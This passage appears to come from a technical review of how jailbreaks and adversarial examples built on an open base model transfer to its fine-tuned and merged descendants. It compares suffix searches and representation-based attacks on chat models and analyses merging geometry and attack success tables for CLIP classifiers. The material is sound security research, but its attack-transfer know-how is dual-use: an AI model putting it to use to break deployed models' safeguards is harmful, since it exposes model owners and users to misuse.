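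On half of the bases, this attack also beat both attacks that the researchers built directly on the fine-tuned target. Those two attacks used older methods, so the comparison mainly shows how much the search method matters. A base and some relatives can't be more useful than the target itself, since an attacker with the target could run a better search on it.

### How much depends on having the right base

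An attack can defeat a fine-tuned model without exploiting anything the model inherited from its base. Some jailbreaks work on many unrelated models, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals in general. To separate these possibilities, Tan and colleagues built attacks on each base and tried them on fine-tuned versions of the others. Attacks built on the target's own base and on a different base are tried on the same target, so any general weakening of its refusals helps both. The difference in their success is what the attacker gains from knowing which base the target came from.

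With the suffix search, prompts built on a model's own base transferred significantly better than prompts built on unrelated bases. With the researchers' own attack, the model's own base was usually the best source, but many mismatched pairs still had success rates above 60%. Prompts built on Qwen-7b-chat with this attack worked better on a fine-tuned DeepSeek than on a fine-tuned Qwen-7b. Llama-2-13b-chat was a much poorer source, averaging about 37% on models from other bases. Much of the success of the strongest attack in the study therefore comes from weaknesses that chat models share, and using the model's own base increases that success.

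The exact checkpoint sometimes matters a great deal. The researchers also tested an ensemble attack built on Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. It reached 40.2% on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b-chat but only 0.6% on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-13b-chat, the larger model from the same release. An attacker who knows only that a product is "Built with Llama" may therefore still need to find out which Llama model it uses.

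### Why an attack can survive fine-tuning

A language model turns each prompt into internal representations before it produces an answer. A fine-tuned model has similar weights to its base, so the two tend to represent a prompt in similar ways. If a jailbreak makes the base comply by changing how it represents the prompt, it may do the same to the fine-tuned model.

Tan and colleagues recorded the base model's internal states as it processed jailbreaks built on it, then trained a linear classifier to predict from those states whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned model. They tested the classifier on a fine-tuned model left out of the training. In the Llama-2-7b-chat family, it was right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards, even when the model left out was the mathematics one. How good 75% is depends on how evenly the outcomes divided, because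 always predicting failure would be just as accurate if three-quarters of the jailbreaks had failed to transfer.

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) give a more general account that doesn't depend on ancestry. They studied 20 open-weight models and 33 kinds of jailbreak. To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same harmless prompts and compared the resulting representations. The individual numbers in two models' representations don't correspond, so measures of this kind usually check whether prompts that are close together in one model's representations are also close together in the other's.

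Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer when the models' representations were more similar and when the jailbreak was stronger on the model it came from. Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. They suggest that requests in ordinary language exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of one model.

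This is only a correlation. Models with similar representations may also have had similar training data or safety training, and either could explain why the same jailbreaks work on them. The researchers therefore tried to change the similarity directly. They took three pairs of models and used distillation, training one model in each pair (the student) on the other's (the teacher's) answers. They used only answers to harmless prompts. To preserve the students' safeguards, they also trained the students on their own refusals of harmful requests.

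Similarity rose most between a Gemma 2 teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 student, from 0.28 to 0.42. Few pairs of models in the earlier analysis had scored above 0.5. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student worked more often on the teacher after distillation. This was true of both existing jailbreaks and new ones that the researchers built on the students.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't isolate similarity as the cause. A student trained on a teacher's answers also picks up the teacher's phrasing and answering habits, which might help jailbreaks transfer too. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. The researchers think this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. The 2025 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*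 stated that raising similarity "causally increases transfer". The 2026 abstract replaces "causally" with "systematically", which fits the evidence better.

On this account, jailbreaks should transfer well from a base model to its fine-tuned versions, which start out identical to it. This is an extrapolation from experiments that mostly brought unrelated models closer together. When the researchers distilled Llama 3 8B into a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family, the similarity between the two models hardly changed.

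*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) helps explain why a shared starting point could matter for whether attacks transfer. It proves, for a simple case, that two networks can give the same output for every input and still represent the inputs differently. It also reports that attacks on a model's internal states, rather than its input, jailbroke the language models they were built for but failed on others. Between models that take both images and text, such attacks did transfer when the models' representations were sufficiently aligned. A fine-tuned model's representations probably stay largely aligned with its base's, because fine-tuning starts from the base's weights.

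Whether a jailbreak transfers depends on the jailbreak itself as well as the pair of models. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) found that suffixes transfer more often when they push a model's internal state further from the direction associated with refusal. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix would transfer.

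### What weakens the inheritance

How much of an image classifier the owner trains strongly affects how well attacks built on other models work against it. In Arakelyan and colleagues' experiments, attacks built on other fine-tuned classifiers worked almost as well as attacks with full access to the target when the owner had trained only the new layers, but much less well when the owner had trained the whole model.

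Tan and colleagues found almost no difference of this kind between chat models fine-tuned the ordinary way and those fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. On models fine-tuned on one of the general-instruction datasets, their attack averaged 77.0% with LoRA and 75.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. This is compatible with the classifier result because LoRA isn't much like training only the top of a classifier. Its additions can change the representations throughout the network, so neither group of chat models contained the base unchanged.

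Adding training with human feedback to the fine-tuning lowered the average to 66.9%, the largest reduction among the variations tested, which also included compressing the weights and watermarking the output. Most of the weakness remained, but it's plausible that training aimed at how a model responds to requests removes more of it than training on an unrelated skill.

Tan and colleagues found that their attack's success stayed largely stable when they varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, although longer fine-tuning should in principle take a model further from its base. Training on the scale of pretraining might have a larger effect, but neither study tested it.

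A new output layer rules out some attacks. For example, an attacker can't push a picture from "gun" to "not a gun" on a base that has no such labels. The backbone attack avoids this problem by targeting the representation. Arakelyan and colleagues found that the number of new layers mattered less than anything else they varied. Chat models usually keep the base's output layer and vocabulary, so an attacker who finds a suffix that makes the base begin a compliant answer can target the same words in the fine-tuned model.

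There is only weak evidence that a model is safer when its task is far from what its base was trained on. Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks made using other fine-tuned classifiers worked less well on the pet and flower datasets, which they describe as more specialised, than on the CIFAR datasets. But most of their base models had been trained on ImageNet, which includes over a hundred breeds of dog, so the pet images must have been fairly familiar.

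The mathematics dataset was unlike the others used to fine-tune the chat models. The suffix search built on Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded on 25% of requests against the mathematics model and on 21% to 27% against the other four. Tan and colleagues' attack succeeded on 69%, within the range for the others, even though none of the relatives it used had trained on mathematics. AutoDAN, a different base-only attack, succeeded on 2% of requests against the mathematics model and on 6% to 9% against the others, but with 100 requests per model, that is a difference of only a few answers.

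### Where the studies disagree

The two main studies differ on whether collecting relatives of the target helps an attacker. Arakelyan and colleagues found that the base alone was generally a better surrogate than a fine-tuned relative. In Tan and colleagues' tests, an attack that used both the base and relatives did far better than attacks that used the base alone.

The two studies' results may conflict largely because they used the relatives differently. Arakelyan and colleagues used one at a time and attacked its labels, so an altered picture could exploit a peculiarity of that one classifier. Tan and colleagues used four together with the base, which favours prompts that work on several models. Their closest base-only comparison is SCAV, which also relies on the base's internal states. Using the relatives might account for up to 26 percentage points of the difference between SCAV's average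 and that of their own attack, but the two attacks also differ in other ways.

Techniques from vision also did badly on chat models. When Tan and colleagues combined L4A with the suffix search, the average success rate was 6.5%, compared with 21.9% for the search alone. They suggest that small changes to pixels are too different from changes to a prompt. The choice of layers may also matter, since L4A targets early layers and the signs that a jailbreak would transfer were clearest in deeper ones.

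For merging, the most important disagreement is over how much it helps an attacker to have the target's own base model. Zhe and colleagues found that their suffixes transferred much less well to merges from other model families, while the attack in *One Leak Away* often kept working when built on the wrong base. The value of having the right base evidently depends on the attack. A fair comparison of merged and fine-tuned models should therefore use the same attack on both and repeat it from an unrelated base. Without that repeat, it would be unclear whether a high success rate against a merged model depended on having its base.

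## How merging moves a model relative to its base

Merging could help an attacker who holds only the base model by moving a model's weights back towards the base. The merge coefficients determine whether the weights move closer to the base or further away. It's harder to establish whether models with weights closer to the base are also easier to attack from it.

### Why resemblance to the base should help

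For each pixel value of a picture, a model's input gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss rises as that value increases. Let $g$ be the target's input gradient for a picture $x$, and $g_0$ the base's. If an attacker changes the picture by a small amount $\delta$, the target's loss becomes approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta\cdot g.$$

An attacker who has only the base can't compute $g$, so they push the picture along $g_0$ instead. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much this costs them. If the attacker limits the length of $\delta$ to $\epsilon$, the target's loss rises by about

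$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g_0\cdot g}{\lVert g_0\rVert} = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target itself could raise the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$, so $\cos\varphi$ is the share of the attack's effect that survives the transfer. For a picture with two pixels, a base gradient of (3, 4) and a target gradient of (4, 3) give a cosine of 0.96, and the attack keeps 96% of its effect. If the target's gradient were (4, −3), at right angles to the base's, the attack would achieve nothing.

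Gangwal and Sharma limit the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the change. The best small change therefore moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the base's gradient. The attack loses nothing if the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel. If the gradients' entries roughly follow a bell curve, the surviving share is again about $\cos\varphi$.

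An attack's success also depends on the size of the target's gradient, $\lVert g\rVert$. A model whose loss changes steeply with its input is easier to attack from any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, and found that attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradients were better aligned with the target's.

The link to the weights comes from applying the same kind of approximation again. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the target's weights and the base's. If $\Delta$ is small,

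$$g \approx g_0 + M\Delta,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the effect of each weight on each entry of the gradient. Suppose $M$ never lengthens a vector by more than a factor $K$. The gradient then changes by at most $K\lVert\Delta\rVert$, and a little trigonometry gives

$$\cos\varphi \ge \sqrt{1-\left(\frac{K\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)^2}$$

as long as $K\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is smaller than $\lVert g_0\rVert$. A model that has moved only a short way from its base must therefore have a similar gradient. A model that has moved a long way may or may not have one.

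The distance a model's weights move is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes, because the direction matters so much. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) shows this with CLIP, the model that Gangwal and Sharma later used as their base. On eight image tasks, the smallest version tested had an average accuracy of 48.3%, which fine-tuning raised to 90.2%. Moving the weights in a random direction instead, by the same distance in every layer as fine-tuning had, gave an accuracy of 45.7%. Most directions in weight space seem to have little effect on what a model does, and fine-tuning finds one of the few that have a large effect.

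### Where the approximation fails

An attack on an image usually takes several steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The final image may be so far from the original that the gradient at the starting point no longer describes the loss. Demontis and colleagues note that the linear approximation can hold for larger changes if the model's loss curves only slightly, but deep networks often don't meet this condition.

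The derivation fits jailbreaks even less well, because a suffix search replaces whole tokens and no replacement is small enough for the approximation to hold. Similar language models may still respond similarly, but the formula can't be used to predict how often a suffix will transfer.

The formula also predicts a rise in loss, whereas studies count changed labels or harmful answers. An attack much stronger than necessary can lose most of its effect in transfer and still change the label.

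### How far a merge is from its base

Suppose an owner merges $T$ constituents, all at the same distance $r$ from the base, and their task vectors are at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of the task vectors has length $\sqrt{T}\,r$. Task arithmetic multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, so the merged model's distance from the base is

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{TA}}-\theta_0\rVert = \lambda\sqrt{T}\,r.$$

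For plain averaging, $\lambda$ is $1/T$ and the distance is $r/\sqrt{T}$. The same reasoning gives the distance from the merged model to each constituent.

| Merge | Distance from the base | Distance from each constituent |
|---|---|---|
| Seven constituents, averaged | 0.38r | 0.93r |
| Seven constituents, task arithmetic with λ = 0.3 | 0.79r | 1.01r |
| Two constituents, averaged | 0.71r | 0.71r |
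| Two constituents, task arithmetic with λ = 1 | 1.41r | 1.00r |

A model that has only been fine-tuned is at distance $r$ from the base. Averaging seven constituents puts the merged weights much closer to the base, while adding two task vectors at full strength puts them farther from it than either constituent. The merged model is at distance $r$ when $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.38 for seven constituents and 0.71 for two.

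The toy model with two weights is an exact example of this. Its base is at (10, 5), and its task vectors, (4, 2) and (2, −4), are at right angles and both have length 4.47. The averaged model, (13, 4), is 3.16 from the base, and the model with both task vectors added in full, (16, 3), is 6.32 from it.

Other merging methods give a wider range of distances from the base. In the toy model, TIES with λ = 1 gives (13, 1), which is 5 from the base, slightly farther than either constituent. Model Stock returns the base itself. DARE lengthens the task vectors because it scales up the entries it keeps. If it deletes nine entries in ten and multiplies the rest by ten, a task vector becomes about 3.2 times as long. Much of that added length may have little effect on behaviour, like Ilharco and colleagues' random move.

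### Are task vectors really at right angles?

The evidence that task vectors are nearly at right angles comes mainly from Ilharco and colleagues, who measured the cosines between the task vectors of CLIP models fine-tuned on eight image tasks. Most pairs were nearly at right angles, which the researchers suggest is why several task vectors can be added to one model with little interference. The largest cosines were between similar tasks. One group of similar tasks used two datasets of digits and one of traffic signs, which often contain numbers, and another used two datasets of satellite images.

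All five of those datasets are among the seven that Gangwal and Sharma merged, so their merges probably depart from the ideal case more than the original eight tasks suggest. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) also includes heatmaps that show significant correlation between the task vectors of CLIP-type models, in two sizes, after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper proposes a change to fine-tuning that makes the vectors closer to orthogonal.

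Even a modest correlation matters when there are many constituents. If the average cosine between pairs of task vectors is $c$, the distance becomes

$$\lambda r\sqrt{T\big(1+(T-1)c\big)}.$$

With seven constituents and $c = 0.1$, averaging leaves the merged model 0.48r from the base, compared with 0.38r at $c = 0$. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.3 leaves it 1.00r away, the same distance as a single fine-tuned model. Gangwal and Sharma don't state their coefficient, so the table's 0.3 is only illustrative, and their task-arithmetic merges could be on either side of the crossover.

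Language models' task vectors may be further from orthogonal. Some of Zhe and colleagues' merges combine two coding models or two general-instruction models, whose task vectors probably point in similar directions. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) points out that the original task-arithmetic experiments mostly covered nearly orthogonal tasks. In its own experiments, task arithmetic performed quite differently when the tasks were aligned or contradictory.

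Constituents also differ in their distance from the base. If one is three times as far from the base as another, and their task vectors are at right angles, their average is 1.58 times as far from the base as the nearer constituent. An average can be farther from the base than its nearest constituent, but never farther than its farthest, whatever the angles.

Distance between weights is an unreliable guide to how well attacks transfer. An average of seven fine-tuned models is much closer to the base than to any of its constituents, yet Gangwal and Sharma's strongest transfer attack worked better from the task's constituent than from the base. The averaged model has moved only a seventh of the way along each task vector, but in a direction that matters for the task.

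### What a shared low-loss region implies

Researchers often explain why merging works by saying that models fine-tuned from one base lie in the same low-loss basin, a connected region of weight space where the models all perform well. The usual formal version is linear mode connectivity. Two models with weights $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ have this property on a dataset if every model on the straight line between them has about the same loss as they do:

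$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha\theta_i+(1-\alpha)\theta_j)\approx\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\approx\mathcal{L}(\theta_j)\quad\text{for all }\alpha\text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Zhe and colleagues argue that because merged models share a basin, they also share weaknesses that come from the base. That doesn't follow from linear mode connectivity, which concerns the average loss on a dataset of ordinary examples, whereas an attacker looks for unusual inputs. Two models can have the same low loss on every photograph in a test set and fail on entirely different altered photographs. Similarly, all the models in a basin might refuse plainly worded harmful requests, but this wouldn't show that the same adversarial suffix defeats them all.

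The property may not hold for the models that people usually merge. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* that the definition requires both models to have about equal loss on the same dataset. A model fine-tuned on satellite images and one fine-tuned on traffic signs generally don't meet this requirement.

Models can also share weaknesses without sharing a basin. *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for publishers to stop others from merging their models, by changing a model's weights so that it works almost exactly as before but merges badly with its relatives. A language model's attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to one another, use the product of two sets of weights, and part of the method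 relies on this. Suppose the two weights are 2 and 3, with a product of 6. Changing them to −2 and −3 leaves the product at 6, so the model behaves as before. But if someone averages the changed model with the original, both weights become 0, and so does the product.

The published method changes only some directions in this way and approximates other parts of the network. The original and protected models have weights that are far apart, and merging the two would fail. But they give almost identical outputs for the same inputs, so an attack built on the original should still work on the protected model. Position in weight space is therefore useful evidence about shared weaknesses only for models produced by ordinary fine-tuning and merging.

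### When averaging weights averages features

Zhou and colleagues found a property that is more informative about attacks, because it describes what happens to individual inputs. They call it cross-task linearity. Let $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ be the features that a model with weights $\theta$ computes at layer $\ell$. Two fine-tuned models have this property if, at every layer,

$$f^{(\ell)}(\alpha\theta_i+(1-\alpha)\theta_j)\approx\alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_i)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_j).$$

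Averaging two models' weights gives nearly the same features as running both models and averaging their features. Researchers tested this on small image networks first, then on larger vision and text models, and found that the merged model's features had nearly the same direction and length as the averaged features. The two models' own features differed noticeably from each other, so the agreement wasn't just a result of merging near-identical models. The researchers warn that the property may not be universal, and their partial proof links it to a flat loss and a short distance between the two models.

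At the last layer, the features are the scores for each label. If cross-task linearity holds there, an averaged classifier picks the label with the highest average score across its constituents. An altered picture that makes every constituent prefer the same wrong label will therefore fool the averaged classifier too. But if the constituents make different mistakes, the averaged classifier may label the picture correctly. The scores below are for an altered photograph of a gun.

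| Model | Gun | Drill | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent A | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Constituent B | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Average of A and B | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The attack fools both constituents, but not their average.

Averaging can also bring back a weakness that fine-tuning had removed. Suppose an altered picture makes the base score a wrong label 2 points above the right one. Six of the seven constituents make the same 2-point error, but the seventh, which the owner fine-tuned for the task, scores the right label 5 points above the wrong one. The averaged model keeps only a seventh of that 7-point improvement, so it still scores the wrong label 1 point above the right one. If the scores change in proportion to $\lambda$, task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.3$ keeps 2.1 of the 7 points and narrowly classifies the picture correctly, while $\lambda = 1$ keeps the whole improvement.

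This is the clearest way merging could make a model easier to attack from its base than fine-tuning does. But it requires cross-task linearity to hold on attacked inputs, and Zhou and colleagues tested ordinary ones. Cross-task linearity is also defined only for points between two models. When seven models are merged, task arithmetic with λ = 0.3 moves more than twice as far from the base as averaging does, in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues also use linearity to explain task arithmetic, but the approximation is likely to become less accurate as the merge moves farther from the base.

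### Three explanations of greater exposure

If merged models do turn out to be easier to attack than fine-tuned ones, nearness to the base is only one possible reason. The others are easier to compare with it using the margin $m$, the amount by which a model's score for its chosen label exceeds its score for the runner-up. Under the same small-change approximation as before, an attack changes the label when

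$$\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m\rVert\cos\varphi > m.$$

Here $\nabla_x m$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the picture, and $\varphi$ is now the angle between the attacker's push and the direction that shrinks the target's margin fastest. Merging can make an attack succeed more often by reducing $\varphi$ or the margin. It could also make the target more sensitive overall, which would have much the same effect as a smaller margin.

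A merged model with small coefficients may be easier to attack from the base because it stays near the base, so its gradient is more like the base's and an attack built on the base aligns better with it. If so, the attacker's advantage should shrink as the coefficients grow, and disappear if the attacker uses an unrelated model. A merge that is farther from the base than its constituents are should also generally be harder to attack from the base than they are.

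**Averaged gradients.** Gangwal and Sharma proposed an explanation for why weight averaging was the merging method most vulnerable to transfer attacks in their tests. Starting from cross-task linearity, they conjecture that the averaged model's input gradient is approximately the average of its constituents' gradients, each scaled to length one. They then prove that this average has the highest mean cosine with the constituents' gradients of any direction. An attack built on one constituent would therefore tend to transfer well to the averaged model. Other merging methods would move the gradient away from this average because their coefficients differ from $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of constituents.

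The proof is sound, but the conjecture doesn't follow from cross-task linearity, because two functions can have nearly equal values everywhere and very different slopes. Gangwal and Sharma therefore tested the conjecture by measuring the cosine between each merged model's gradient and the centre of the constituents' gradients. If the conjecture were accurate, the cosine for weight averaging would be close to 1. It was 0.0283, compared with 0.0087 for the other methods, so the averaged model's gradient was closer to the centre than the others' but still almost at right angles to it.

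They also measured the average cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the merged model's, which was 0.0827 for weight averaging and 0.0089 for the other methods. These values are more significant than they look, because two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular when there are many pixels. The version of CLIP in the main experiments takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, and a typical random cosine for that many values is about 0.003. The cosine for weight averaging is around 30 times that size, while the cosine for the other methods is only about three times.

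The statistical evidence for a difference between the methods is very strong, but it doesn't favour averaged gradients over nearness to the base as the explanation. The published scores combine two kinds of surrogate, the base and the constituent model for the task. If most of the alignment is with the base, nearness explains the difference at least as well, because averaging leaves the merged model less than half as far from the base as task arithmetic with λ = 0.3 does.

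The constituents as a group may not be responsible for the alignment. Gangwal and Sharma's proof implies that a merged model's mean cosine with its constituents can't exceed its cosine with the centre on any picture where the latter is positive. The average cosine with the surrogates was about three times the average cosine with the centre, so the alignment probably came mostly from the base or from the one constituent trained for the task. Separate scores for the two surrogates would show which.

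The scores are also too low for the averaged model's gradient to be the base's gradient plus a small correction. If the base accounted for all the alignment, and the researchers weighted the two surrogates equally, the averaged model's cosine with the base would be only about 0.17. Taken literally, the small-change formula would then predict that attacks lose over 80% of their effect in transfer, yet Gangwal and Sharma's strongest attack had an average relative success rate above 95%. Either the attacks were so strong that a small part of their effect was enough, or their later steps found directions that the gradients at the original image don't reveal.

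Merged classifiers are usually less accurate than the models they combine, and a less accurate model often prefers its chosen label by only a small amount. A small change to the input can then change the label, whatever surrogate the attacker used, and Gangwal and Sharma count any such label change as a successful attack. The language-model equivalent would be a merged model that only just refuses harmful requests, so that many unrelated jailbreaks work on it.

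Accuracy can't fully explain the differences between merging methods. On photographs of cars, the averaged model was right 63% of the time and the task-arithmetic model 58%. On one of the satellite datasets, their accuracies were 72% and 69%. In both cases, Gangwal and Sharma's strongest attack, built on the base model, fooled the averaged model more often, even though it was more accurate. However, accuracy is only a rough substitute for the margin, because a model can be right by a small amount or wrong by a large one.

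An experiment with an unrelated surrogate gives better evidence. When the researchers built the same attack on the merged models' own base, it changed the averaged model's labels more often than the task-arithmetic model's on all seven tasks. When they built it on a pretrained CLIP model with a different architecture, ResNet-50, it did so on only two. If the difference were due to the averaged model's thinner margins, that model should have been easier to fool from either surrogate. The result fits better with the averaged model being closer to the base, although averaged gradients could also explain it.

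Thin margins could still explain a difference between merged models and single fine-tuned ones. Checking this would require testing the attacks built on ResNet-50 against the unmerged constituent models as well, and the researchers' published results for that surrogate don't include those tests.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An experimenter could test all three by fixing the constituents and varying only $\lambda$. The merged models would lie on a straight line that starts at the base and passes through the plain average at $\lambda = 1/T$.

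| Explanation | Where on the line attacks should succeed most | Which surrogates should benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the base | Close to λ = 0, then less and less as λ grows | The base |
| Averaged gradients | At λ = 1/T, with less success on either side | The constituents |
| Thin margins | Away from the most accurate value of λ | Any model, including unrelated ones |

More than one explanation could be true, so the results might combine these patterns. The experimenter would also have to compare pictures that the models classify correctly by similar margins, because accuracy changes along the line too.

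Gangwal and Sharma's weight-averaging and task-arithmetic models are two points on such a line. The averaged model, at $\lambda = 1/T$, is closer to the base, so it should be the easier of the two to attack whether the cause is nearness to the base or averaged gradients. Testing a merge with a coefficient below $1/T$ would distinguish these explanations. If nearness is the cause, attacks built on the base should succeed even more often on that merge than on the plain average.

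## Image classifiers: attacks built on the base, tested on merged models

The evidence on merged image classifiers comes from two works by Gangwal and Sharma. *Investigating Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Model Merging*, a conference poster from August 2025, suggested that merging might make classifiers harder to attack. A month later, *Merge Now, Regret Later* concluded that merging makes them easier to attack.

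The poster's evidence is 48 comparisons between a merged model and the surrogate on which the researchers built the attack. In 46 of them, the attack succeeded no more often on the merged model than on the surrogate. Gangwal and Sharma wrote that merging could provide a "free lunch" of adversarial robustness, borrowing the phrase from work in which merging weakened backdoors planted in a constituent model. The survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) cites several studies in which merging made models more robust, but also warns that open weights help attackers against fine-tuned relatives. As late as November 2025, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* credited weight averaging with strengthening models against adversarial attacks and jailbreaks.

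The poster covered two merging methods and three datasets, and the later paper covers eight variants and seven datasets. The main change, though, was that the researchers now emphasised how much of the attack's success survived the transfer. The poster's 46 cases don't show that merging protects anything, because an attack usually works best on the model it was built on, whether or not the target is a merge. In the later paper's main results, the attack still succeeded no more often on the merged model than on the surrogate in 89 of 112 cases.

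Finding out whether merging makes a model easier to attack requires comparing merged models with models that are only fine-tuned. The paper's statistical tests all compare merging methods with one another, but its tables also include the results of every attack on the fine-tuned models, so readers can compare merged and fine-tuned models themselves.

### The experiment

Gangwal and Sharma used a version of CLIP built on ViT-B/32, a transformer that processes a picture as a grid of square patches. They took a model fine-tuned for each of the seven tasks and merged all seven in four separate ways: weight averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and AdaMerging. They also made a version of each merge with representation surgery, for a total of eight merged models. For each task, they built attacks on two surrogates, the base model and the constituent model fine-tuned for that task.

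Five of the six attacks follow the surrogate's gradient. FGSM takes a single large step, and I-FGSM takes many small ones. PGD also takes small steps but starts from a random point near the original picture. NI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step partly continues the previous ones, and TI-FGSM smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. Both were designed to transfer well. The sixth attack, Square, needs no surrogate. It tries random changes to square patches, checks the target's outputs, and keeps the changes that help.

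On six of the datasets, the attacker could change each colour value by up to about 6% of its full range. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the limit was 30%, because the attacks had worked poorly at the lower limit. A change that large can be easy to see, so the MNIST results are weaker evidence about attacks that a person wouldn't notice.

### Merged and fine-tuned models attacked from the same base

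NI-FGSM was the strongest transfer attack. The table gives the percentage of each target model's answers that it changed when the researchers built it on the base model. The last row gives simple averages over the seven tasks.

| Task | Fine-tuned only | Weight averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (car models) | 87.5 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 87.8 | 91.1 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 21.4 | 72.0 | 44.7 | 58.3 | 36.5 |
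| EuroSAT (land use from satellites) | 69.2 | 79.8 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 30.5 | 74.8 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 20.2 | 65.1 | 55.6 | 57.3 | 51.8 |
| RESISC45 (scenes from above) | 69.8 | 79.1 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.9 | 71.3 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| Mean | 50.4 | 76.3 | 63.9 | 68.7 | 64.7 |

An attacker with only the base model changed about half of the fine-tuned models' answers and about three-quarters of the averaged model's. The other merges fell in between. Only task arithmetic on Cars resisted the attack better than the fine-tuned model in the table.

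The averages combine two different patterns. On MNIST, GTSRB and SVHN, fine-tuning had made the model much harder to attack using the base, and merging undid much of that protection. On SVHN, for example, the attack changed 90% of the base model's predictions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's and 65% of the averaged model's. On Cars, the attack worked equally well on the base and the fine-tuned model, so merging had little protection to undo.

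On the three tasks where merging lowered accuracy most, fine-tuning had raised it by 51 to 66 percentage points. The base model could barely classify house numbers or traffic signs, so fine-tuning had to change a lot about how it processed those images, and averaging seven models kept only a seventh of each change. But a large gain from fine-tuning doesn't always lead to a large loss from merging. On EuroSAT, fine-tuning added 54 points, and merging lowered accuracy much less.

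With the other four transfer attacks, again built on the base, the fine-tuned models were still the least exposed on average and weight averaging the most:

| Attack | Fine-tuned only | Weight averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.0 | 56.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| I-FGSM | 26.1 | 65.7 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 54.0 |
| PGD | 29.2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 62.1 | 58.7 |
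| TI-FGSM | 6.6 | 32.0 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 19.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 50.4 | 76.3 | 63.9 | 68.7 | 64.7 |

The merged model was easier to attack than the fine-tuned model in 133 of 140 comparisons, which covered four merging methods, seven tasks and five attacks. Four of the seven exceptions are FGSM on MNIST, where one large step with the bigger budget changed 92% of even the fine-tuned model's answers. The other three are task arithmetic on Cars. With the four merges that use representation surgery included, the merged model was easier to attack in 257 of 280 comparisons.

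These comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same seven fine-tuned models and one merge per method. They are convincing evidence that these particular merges were easier to attack from the base than the fine-tuned models that went into them, but they don't measure how much the result would vary with new fine-tuning runs or a different set of models.

### The 95% relative success rate

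The paper's headline figure is a relative transfer success rate of over 95%. This is the attack's success rate on the merged models divided by its success rate on the surrogate. Gangwal and Sharma state that the relative rate exceeded 95% in 10 of 14 cases, one for each combination of task and surrogate, but their table shows only nine such cases. The average over the 14 cases is about 98.5%, as they report.

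Without the DTD dataset, the average relative rate for attacks built on the base falls from 100% to 84%. On DTD, NI-FGSM changed only 32.7% of the base's own answers but 63.4% of the merged models' answers, a relative rate of 194%. A ratio above 100% isn't an error in itself, as *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes of a similar ratio for detectors of altered images.

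Gangwal and Sharma suggest that the base resisted because it was less accurate and because noise obscured its gradients. A simpler reason may be that the base already mislabelled 56% of the texture photographs. The paper's formulas push each picture away from its true label, which needn't change a label that is already wrong. However, the attacker they describe has only unlabelled pictures, so they may have used the surrogate's own labels instead, in which case this explanation fails.

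The relative rate is also a poor guide for an attacker choosing a surrogate. The researchers repeated NI-FGSM with CLIP models built on ResNet-50, an older architecture. The averages below cover all eight merged models and seven tasks.

| Surrogate | Answers changed on the merged models | Relative success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The merged models' own base | 66.5% | 100.0% |
| The constituent for the task | 94.8% | 97.1% |
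| ResNet-50, not fine-tuned | 40.3% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned for the task | 58.7% | 114.0% |

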